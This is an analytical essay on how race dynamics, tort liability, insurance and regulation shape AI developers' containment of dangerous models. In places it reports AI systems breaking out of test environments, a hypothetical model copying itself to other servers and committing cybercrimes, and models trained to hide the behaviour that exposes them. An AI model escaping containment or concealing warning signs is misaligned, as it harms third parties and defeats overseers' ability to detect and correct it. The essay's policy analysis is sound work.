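Gan measures the pressure by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, a reduction of 0.25% a month is enough to offset the loss from waiting. A racing lab requires 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 points offset the loss from waiting, 0.5 come from the hazard externality and about 7.5 come from the contest.

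| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. The hazard externality also matters. If Gan removes it first, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The two forces multiply each other, since a lab that counts a third of the danger needs only a third as much reward to accept it. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap.

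The common rule in this comparison sets a research share of 0.06%, which is close to a ban on capability research, and the labs would have to keep to it for nearly six years. The version that allows at most a year's delay looks more realistic politically but still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

If only one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by a single firm, because in their model a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the competitors' response depends on the size of the prize, and in the main scenario they barely respond to a small cut by one lab.

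### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the 50% research share, the discount rate and the size of the prize. Gan then set the strength of the contest to whatever value made racing labs choose 50%. The contest's large share of the pressure is therefore partly built into the assumptions, as Gan acknowledges. The exercise does show that impatience and the hazard externality alone could not produce such a fast race in such a dangerous situation.

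The contest explains less of the gap when the danger is lower. With a 25% risk of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%, and the contest explains an average of 44% of the gap, so the hazard externality becomes the larger part. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, no contest, however strong, makes the labs choose a 50% share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Those surveys asked a broader question than the one in the model, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the headline numbers are clearly based on a pessimistic scenario.

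Fudenberg and Koh's figures are also illustrations, and nobody has measured α, β or the effective hazard for real companies. Armstrong and colleagues do not try to estimate μ or enmity. The models are useful for showing which changes would help, but much less useful for predicting how much.

### Does danger restrain rivals by itself?

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that a high enough hazard rules out perpetual racing. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, describe a similar pattern among developers who copy whoever does best. In a short race, unsafe behaviour spreads against the common interest only at intermediate levels of risk, from about a 33% to a 78% chance of disaster if unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Safe behaviour spreads without regulation when the risk is higher than this, and developers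 are collectively better off taking the risk when it is lower.

*The Suicide Region* notes that the United States and China are speeding up their investment even though they acknowledge that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan argues that if the catastrophe would destroy both rivals no matter who caused it, the risk doesn't affect either one's decision, and each acts only on its wish not to lose. Dziuda gives much the same explanation for why firms race for a prize with negative value. The labs in Gan's model also race at full speed despite a 75% chance of catastrophe.

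The disagreement is mainly about whether a competitor can make itself safer by holding back. In Cimpeanu and colleagues' model, only developers who took risks lose their winnings in a disaster, so a careful developer avoids that loss. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a disaster harms both firms, but the risk depends on the more advanced one, so the leader can reduce the danger to itself by slowing down. Tan's rivals can't protect themselves this way, because each expects the other to cause the disaster anyway.

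Tan's view seems more convincing for the largest catastrophes, especially when two rivals are closely matched and neither trusts the other. Fear seems more likely to restrain a company from risking smaller accidents, because it would suffer most of the loss itself. An individual developer may therefore have the least reason to hold back when the potential harm most needs preventing.

These models also assume that competitors know the risk and respond to it sensibly. But competitors disagree about the risk, and an optimist may keep racing at a level of risk that would stop everyone else. Polborn's result about the most reckless player suggests how much damage one such optimist could do. Experiments can test whether people behave as these models predict.

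### From speed to containment

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) comes closest to addressing containment, because each of its two firms chooses whether to release its AI system immediately or test it for a period first. If the system proves unsafe, society suffers more harm than the firm has to pay for. A firm that releases early and turns out to have a safe system keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives.

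Two competing firms may both release their AI systems early to avoid falling behind, even when testing would reveal every fault and they would jointly earn more by waiting. This is more likely if being first brings a large advantage. It is also more likely if the systems are so similar that both will probably prove safe, because a head start is worth more against a rival with a working product than against one that would have to withdraw. Sometimes there are two equilibria, and a firm releases early only because it fears that the other will. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out (FOMO).

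Choi and colleagues also find that danger eventually restrains the firms. As the chance of an unsafe system rises, firms stop racing to the bottom and instead hold back too much, each hoping to learn from the other's release. When the risk is higher still, neither releases early. But the paper assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and so prevent further harm. Since nobody can recall downloaded weights, their finding is more reassuring about online services than about open-weight models.

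Haste can explain why developers loosen some parts of containment. Reviewing logs, vetting training environments and testing a model before release all take time, so a developer in a hurry will be tempted to do less of each, as Anthropic's unvetted training environments suggest. Haste explains much less about a lapse such as the unchecked internet connection in Anthropic's tests.

Competition can even strengthen one part of containment, the guarding of model weights, because a rival could catch up by stealing them. This possibility does not arise in the models of competition, where faster development always means more danger or less safety.

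Gan's result about open source shows that development can slow while containment weakens. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have to weigh all the danger its research added. In the model, labs would slow to the pace that the common rule would set. But Gan counts only the danger that a system will escape its developer's control or pursue unintended goals, and leaves out what foreign rivals do with the findings. Publication would also teach many more people how to build the dangerous systems. Real labs would publish late and keep some of their work private, which would restore some of the competition.

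Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, in September 2026. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it does not limit speed and each lab still gains as much by going faster. Audits could lower the risk by making labs do more safety research, but only up to a point. If every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in a race would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share under a common rule, it would be 4.1%. Gan's conclusion is about speed, and Gan does not model the monitoring and oversight themselves. An audit that found an open connection would improve containment even if development continued at the same speed.

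Better safety can also encourage developers to speed up. When Gan makes safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their research share at 50%. But because each lab now has less to fear from moving fast, they raise that share to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Stronger containment might have a similar effect if developers use some of the extra protection to test more dangerous models or give them more access.

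## Do people behave as the race models predict?

There is little direct evidence on whether people respond to risk as the formal race models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with an online game in which pairs of strangers played as rival companies. Their experiment is about speed and safety in development, so it bears on containment only where loosening containment saves time.

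### The game

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Players also earned a small sum each round in experimental currency units (ECUs), worth 2p each.

| A player's earnings per round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

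Unsafe paid more in every round, whatever the rival did, but it added a risk at the end of the race. The player who had moved furthest won 100 ECUs (£2), and tied players split the prize. The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser kept the small round payments and faced no risk.

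The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, so nobody could plan to speed up in the last round. Some pairs played with a maximum risk of 10%, others with 60% or 90%.

### What the arithmetic predicts

The simplest players choose one option and stick to it. A race lasts nine rounds on average, so two players who always choose Safe can each expect 59 ECUs, which is half the prize plus one ECU per round. The totals for other pairings depend on the maximum risk.

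| Expected earnings in ECUs | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that when the maximum risk is below about 0.515, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose Unsafe. Between 0.515 and about 0.921, both playing Safe and both playing Unsafe are equilibria. Above 0.921, the only equilibrium is for both to play Safe. The invented example with the $2 billion and $5 billion thresholds had the same three zones.

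The risk in this game works like a penalty that falls on one firm for its own conduct, such as a fine. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90%, which is still within the middle zone, makes it far less rewarding for both firms to be reckless, but a firm that turns Safe alone still does slightly worse (5.4 ECUs against 6.8). A regulator in this position might achieve more by convincing each firm that the other will hold back than by raising the fine. The penalty would work regardless of what firms expect of each other only if it wiped out a consistently unsafe winner's earnings more than 92% of the time, and few courts or regulators are that reliable.

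These thresholds depend on the prize. If players competed only for the round payments, the upper threshold would be 0.70 by the same arithmetic, so a less certain penalty would be enough.

Penalties look even weaker when players can react to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Always playing Safe is then not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can play Unsafe once, return to Safe and win by half a step. In a nine-round race, that one move carries a risk of only 10% even when the maximum risk is 90%. A penalty that grows with the number of violations therefore does little to deter a single well-timed one, which matters because releasing a dangerous model takes only one decision.

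At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other. If the rival always plays Unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind, so they win no prize but face no risk. They avoid the risk only because losers never suffer a setback, unlike in the models where a disaster ruins every competitor.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some dropped out or failed comprehension tests, so the main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

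The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gambles was almost no help in predicting how they would play.

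The researchers added the 10% version later, after the first results differed from their original model's predictions. Players in that version chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in an analysis that also accounts for players' characteristics and the history of the race.

If people stuck to one option, it would be unsurprising to find no difference between 60% and 90%, since both levels fall in the middle zone. But the model with copying strategies predicts frequent Unsafe play up to a maximum risk of about 60% and almost none well above it, at least when its simulated players reliably imitate success. People showed no such drop. The model fits their behavior best when success has very little influence on which strategies spread and random variation is high. People may respond to danger, but much less sharply than the theory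 suggests.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their main predictions, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rival's last choice. In the fullest analysis, for a player who had just chosen Safe and was roughly level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later, though this link was weaker.

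The evidence is weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. One difficulty is that Unsafe moves put players ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that produced it.

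Even the rival's influence narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057) in the type of statistical model the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for differences between pairs. I still expect it to hold up better than the effect of falling behind, because people often copy each other in experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating.

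The experiment had no comparison group playing without an opponent, so it cannot show that competition caused the Unsafe choices. The stakes were also small, with a fixed fee of £2 and a bonus of at most £5. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game could not test whether people hold back to protect others. The options were labelled SAFE and UNSAFE, a clearer warning than a manager gets when deciding whether to skip a review of the logs.

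If companies copy each other as these players seemed to, news that a rival has loosened containment could matter more to a developer than a moderate change in its own legal risk. Such copying would also give developers a reason to make their restraint visible.

### Language models as players

Researchers sometimes use language models as cheap stand-ins for human participants. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the same two-player game and compared them with the people in the original experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han are co-authors, so the study is not an independent check on their work.

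Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but the models played in different ways that averages don't show. Pham and colleagues sorted the records of play using eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. Claude Opus 5 used only two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none of the patterns.

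The AI models also differed in how much they responded to risk. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in nearly every decision when the risk was low and in almost none when it was high, which is closer to the theory's predictions than any of the human results. Gemini 3 Flash went from 100% Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10% to 54% at 90%, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15% throughout.

Small changes to the instructions could affect the models' choices more than the rules of the game did. Pham and colleagues described a company executive to some of the models playing for that company, varying the executive's appetite for risk across six levels. The boldest description produced 50 to 98 percentage points more Unsafe play than the most cautious one, depending on the model. Anyone using such a simulation to forecast companies' behavior could get almost any answer by rewriting the executive's personality.

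It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The result shows why such checks are needed, but this model was not among the seven in the main comparison, and the larger models might or might not pass the same test.

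The follow-up's races with three, four and five players do not resolve the theorists' disagreement about whether more rivals make a race more dangerous. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time as the group grew, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily, and the payoffs changed with the number of players.

### Role-playing exercises

Role-playing exercises are less controlled than experiments, but their setting is more realistic, and players can talk, bargain and mislead each other. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have been developing since 2019. Using cards and dice, players act as government leaders and technology executives whose countries and companies are developing advanced AI.

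The game's three lead facilitators drew on 43 games and nearly four years of experience, up to July 2024. They found that the technology firms in the game generally ended up racing. The firms also stressed safety to governments but often gave it a lower priority internally, the facilitators found, as Axios reports. The online experiment could not have revealed this behaviour, because its players saw each other's moves and had no government to reassure. If real companies behave the same way, a regulator that relies on what executives tell it will overestimate how well the companies contain their systems.

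However, these findings are reported as "generally" and "often" rather than as rates, and they come from a structured interview with the people who ran the games, who may remember dramatic races better than dull cooperation. The game also assumes that all the players want to develop radically transformative AI, so some racing is built in. How the players handled safety once the race had begun is therefore more informative than the fact that they raced.

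RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter crisis exercises for policymakers, researchers and people from industry. Girven, whose team runs them, counted 52 sessions over about a year, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one set of these exercises, in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting edge favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

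This fits the models in which a bigger prize for speed produces more haste. It also suggests that believing in a prize may be enough to produce haste, whether or not the prize exists. But the participants already held their beliefs when they arrived, so those who favoured aggressive policies may have been more likely to see a first-mover advantage.

Other exercises came closer to the work of real decision-makers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions in which players formed a simulated committee of the US National Security Council. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members. Officials know better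 than online volunteers how a government reaches decisions, but three or four sessions are too few to show how often governments would choose one course over another.

The designers also choose the crisis. RAND has now run hundreds of these simulations, and its *"Day After" AGI Games* presents them as a way to prepare decision-makers and test their strategies. A good training exercise may concentrate on emergencies that are rare in real life, just as pilots practise engine failures in a simulator. The exercises can expose a gap in a government's plans, but even hundreds of them cannot show how likely the emergency is. The players also don't face the real consequences of an aggressive response.

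## Can liability and insurance make weak containment expensive?

Tort law makes people compensate others for wrongful harm, so a developer that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. It will check a test machine's network connection if the check costs less than the damages it expects to avoid, without an official having to specify that check. Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be central because it makes developers bear the risks they create for everyone else. He disagrees with three other scholars who see tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate.

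A developer's legal risk depends on the liability rule a court applies. Under negligence, victims must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was.

US courts do not always accept an industry's habits as reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court compared the price of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo and found a breach of the duty of care. A developer that left its test machines online could face the same comparison. But courts mostly compare a company's conduct with its industry's best practice, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). A court may therefore accept weak containment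 as reasonable if every developer's containment is weak.

Under strict liability, judges don't have to decide how much testing or isolation is enough, which developers are still finding out. Developers also have to pay for harm that reasonable precautions fail to prevent, so they have a reason to run fewer dangerous systems. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil proposes treating frontier AI development like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, which the law already regards as abnormally dangerous.

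### When a court cannot make the developer pay

Either rule deters much less if the developer is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages. With $50 billion in assets, the developer in the earlier worked example counts only $0.5 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm. Weil points out that once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it might be. Trout finds strong evidence of this effect in studies of environmental damage, and some evidence that compulsory insurance reduces the effect.

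It is less clear how far the problem applies to AI companies. Trout asked in 2025 whether they could pay a sudden bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, and several start-ups probably could not. OpenAI's ability to pay depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. Trout concluded that the race for market share and founders' overconfidence weaken precautions more than a shortage of assets does. But the harm could be far greater than $20 billion. If an accident did $1 trillion of damage, even a company with several hundred billion dollars in assets would leave much of it uncompensated.

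Victims must also prove who harmed them. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local firm is fairly clearly responsible, but the law on the American developer's share is unsettled. Similarly, if attackers use stolen weights, their victims may never learn which model was involved. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators who neglected security stay liable for harm that third parties cause. The same rule for AI would give developers a direct reason to guard their weights.

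A more basic obstacle is that people cannot sue over harm they don't know about, and some victims of the 2026 break-ins had noticed nothing. The best evidence is the transcripts, which are on the developer's computers. Heavy liability could discourage the developer from searching those transcripts.

### Charging for near misses

The worst AI accidents might leave no working court, and perhaps nobody to bring a claim. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, after smaller accidents that signal the same danger. The victims would receive ordinary compensation, and the court would add punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish and deter. The aim, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers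 Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

Suppose that loosening containment in the worked example also adds a 10% chance of a minor break-in. A catastrophe would leave $950 billion of harm uncompensated, so a 1% chance of one means $9.5 billion in expected uncompensated harm. To recover that sum from minor break-ins, courts would have to charge $95 billion for each one, nearly twice what the developer owns. A much smaller charge of $15 billion per break-in would still deter the developer, because it would raise the expected cost of loosening containment from $0.5 billion to $2 billion, as much as the developer gains by doing so. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous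 capabilities grow. This would help developers cover charges they could not otherwise pay.

Existing law is a serious obstacle. US courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If a break-in cost its victim $1 million, a court could add perhaps $9 million in punitive damages, while the calculation gives billions. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

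Companies might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil accepts this possibility in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The proposed remedy is to base the charge largely on how far preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. A developer that isolates its test machines properly would reduce both. One that only trains its models to avoid the clumsy behaviour that exposes them might remove the warning signs while the catastrophic risk remains.

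In a post for LawAI, a legal research organisation, Weil concedes that the scheme fails for dangers that give no warning. Liability also cannot address the pressure that one lab's progress puts on others. If a new competitor frightens the leading labs into moving faster, no court could sensibly hold the newcomer liable for the accidents that follow.

### How an insurer could charge for weak containment

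Compulsory insurance makes a developer that couldn't afford the damages from an accident pay for the risk in advance. The developer has to buy cover for more than it owns, and insurers charge more when they think a payout is more likely. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, combines this requirement with strict liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims could sue only the developer, which would save on litigation and limit the total risk to insurers. The law would also cap the developer's liability, and Trout argues that a cap much above about $200 billion would probably make developers less active without making them more careful.

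In the worked example, loosening containment adds a 1% chance of an accident that would reach this cap. A developer with $200 billion of cover would therefore pay an extra $2 billion in premium, which equals what it gains by loosening. With less cover, the extra premium would be smaller than the gain, so the developer would still profit from loosening containment.

| Insured liability | Extra premium for loosening | Developer's best choice |
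|---|---|---|
| $2bn | $0.02bn | Loosen |
| $20bn | $0.2bn | Loosen |
| $200bn | $2bn | Break-even if the rival contains, loosen if the rival loosens |
| $500bn | $5bn | Contain if the rival contains, break-even if the rival loosens |

With the two smaller policies, the developer would also risk its own assets, but these add at most $0.5 billion and do not change its choice. The last row is a reason to doubt Trout's figure of $200 billion, since a developer under pressure from a reckless rival would respond to a higher cap.

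A cap also subsidizes the developer, because a limit of $200 billion still leaves other people to bear $8 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits liability, so a legal cap well above a company's assets, backed by insurance, is an improvement. Without any cap, premiums would be prohibitive. The reply is convincing if insurers can supply the cover, but no company can buy anything close to $200 billion of it. In 2025 Trout proposed policies of $2 billion or more, and an extra premium of $20 million would hardly restrain a developer that stands to gain $2 billion.

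With policies of a realistic size, the insurer's conditions matter more than its prices. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover companies that do not use multi-factor authentication, a second check on anyone who logs in. An insurer of AI developers could require offline test machines and live monitoring, send inspectors, and refuse claims from developers that broke the terms. If the law also required developers to have insurance, a developer that no insurer would cover could not legally operate.

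### What nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island

American nuclear power is the main precedent for such a scheme. Insurers would not cover reactors in the industry's early days. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability for a nuclear accident, and the government provided a backstop because insurers and operators would not go ahead without one. Kierans and colleagues observe that the cap did not limit the harm an accident could do.

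Insurers pooled their money to provide the cover, and American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) has a monopoly on the compulsory insurance against harm to the public. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium using an engineering rating based on the inspections. In 1975 Congress added a second layer of cover, under which operators across the country share any accident costs that exceed the plant's own insurance.

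These arrangements did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, though nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without ANI's inspections. The shared second layer had not led operators to police one another either, perhaps because they would pay only after a disaster. A promise to share the costs of an AI disaster afterwards may likewise not make AI developers police one another.

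The accident brought a public and regulatory backlash against the whole industry. When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, the case began to expose poor practices at both companies, and other operators pressed them to settle. Because operators had learned that one company's carelessness could ruin the rest, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, gives operators report cards and spreads good practice. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but when one utility ignored its warnings, it took the warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

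INPO's judgments also affect what operators pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers, sells policies only to INPO members. It uses INPO's inspections to set each plant's terms and premium, so a bad inspection can cost an operator money before anything goes wrong. An AI insurer would similarly need to tie a developer's premium to the quality of its containment.

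The comparison with AI has limits. NEIL mainly covers operators' own losses, such as damage to their plants, which they already have good reason to avoid, but much of the harm from an escaped AI system would fall on third parties. American utilities in 1979 mostly served their own territories, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers to one another, and a federal regulator could take away their licences. Frontier AI developers compete directly, and their technology changes much faster than reactor technology does.

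### Moral hazard and missing data

Insurance can make containment worse. A developer whose insurer will pay for an accident has less reason to prevent one, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout's 2025 analysis examines when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect, and the evidence from other industries is mixed. One study found strong signs that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Another found that drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. Pollution insurance sometimes seems to increase small, frequent releases but reduce catastrophic ones, such as oil spills.

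Trout expects insurers to be most useful for rare, very large accidents that harm outsiders, because ordinary market pressure does little to prevent them. One of the paper's examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. The paper predates the break-ins of July 2026, which were less serious but also happened during tests.

A liability insurer can also save money without making anyone safer. It may help a client hide damaging information or meet formal requirements, as some cyber and employment insurers have done. Under negligence, an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer low safety standards, because courts judge its clients against those standards. Strict liability leaves less room for such tactics, which is one reason Trout favours it.

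Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and they have no such records for AI catastrophes. They have coped with some new risks. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet losses on cyber insurance that year were only 32.4% of premiums. They did much worse with dangers they had not thought to include in their prices, such as the September 11 attacks and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic.

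Insurance gives developers a reason to improve containment only if better containment lowers their premiums. An insurer could stay profitable by charging every developer the same high rate, but a developer would then save nothing by improving its containment. Trout discusses two critics, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers can accurately price the risk of individual AI companies. Trout replies that even crude premiums, based on the size of a company's operations, could discourage developers from deploying too much too soon. Such premiums still would not reward good containment.

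Expert opinion can fill only part of the gap. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. The estimate summarises beliefs, and an insurer cannot use it to judge which developer is the safer client. Records of near misses, like those Anthropic found in its test runs, might be more useful, because an insurer with similar records from several developers could start to compare the developers.

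Trout would require only the few leading developers to carry insurance, and only for catastrophes. They could not use captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent, because a captive would do little to restrain its owner. After talking to insurers, Trout expects them to charge about 6% to 10% of the policy limit for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and to offer little cover above $500 million. The government would then encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers create a pool if the developers did not. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, who understand the technology best. But its owners would be competitors, and they might agree to be lenient with one another. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers AI insurance and so has an interest in the idea, though it did not fund the research.

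### What insurers and courts are doing now

By late 2025, most ordinary business insurance policies did not mention AI, but brokers generally expected them to cover the kinds of AI accidents seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots. Insurers were starting to add exclusions, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, was preparing some for generative AI in general liability insurance. Start-ups such as Armilla AI and Testudo and established insurers such as Munich Re and Chubb had introduced policies specifically for AI, which covered small and medium-sized accidents involving AI products. Since ordinary policies almost always exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, the economy was largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

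Legislators have done little to fill the gap. The European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, though it has revised its general rules on defective products. Tran sees both efforts as responses to victims' difficulty in proving their case. Trout questions the need for California's SB 813, a bill on private regulatory organisations, because a market in insurance for ordinary AI accidents is already emerging. Neither that market nor the revised EU rules would make a developer insure against the escape of a dangerous system.

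American plaintiffs have asked courts to restrict AI development directly. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, mainly over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models share human values.

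The broadest case began on November 12, when four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The complaint relies on California's law against unfair business practices and accuses the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health and enjoyment. It cites the recent break-ins and executives' own warnings that AI could destroy civilisation. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the practices the complaint calls unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and developing superintelligence. As of November 13, no court had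 ruled on the claims.

A court order would avoid several weaknesses of damages. It could take effect before a catastrophe, and nobody would have to price the risk or find the money to pay for it. Because the suit names five rivals, an order could also restrain them all together, so that none lost customers to the others by holding back. OpenAI made a related point about Florida's case, calling for policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". But the order would not bind developers elsewhere, and it will be difficult to persuade a judge to halt an industry over harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. Using executives' warnings as evidence may also discourage other executives from voicing their worries.

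## Can regulation make containment the cheaper choice?

A regulator can penalise a developer for leaving a test machine online before anyone has suffered harm. A court awarding damages usually has to wait for an accident, and after the worst accidents the developer could not pay. But a penalty changes a developer's conduct only if it is large enough and likely enough. Loosening containment stops paying when

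chance of detection × penalty + other private costs > gain from loosening.

In the worked example, the developer gains $2 billion by loosening containment and already expects to lose $0.5 billion from accidents, so the expected penalty must be at least $1.5 billion to deter it. A $3 billion fine with a 50% chance of detection is just enough. If a rival has already loosened its containment, the gain rises to $5 billion and the fine would have to be $9 billion. A fine between $3 billion and $9 billion works only if each developer expects the other to comply.

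The developer has $50 billion in assets, so the state could collect either fine in full. Instead of raising the fine, the state could hire more inspectors, since a $1.5 billion fine would be enough if detection were certain. The example's 50% chance of detection is probably too high. Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of its own model's break-ins, even though it had the transcripts.

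### The fines on the books

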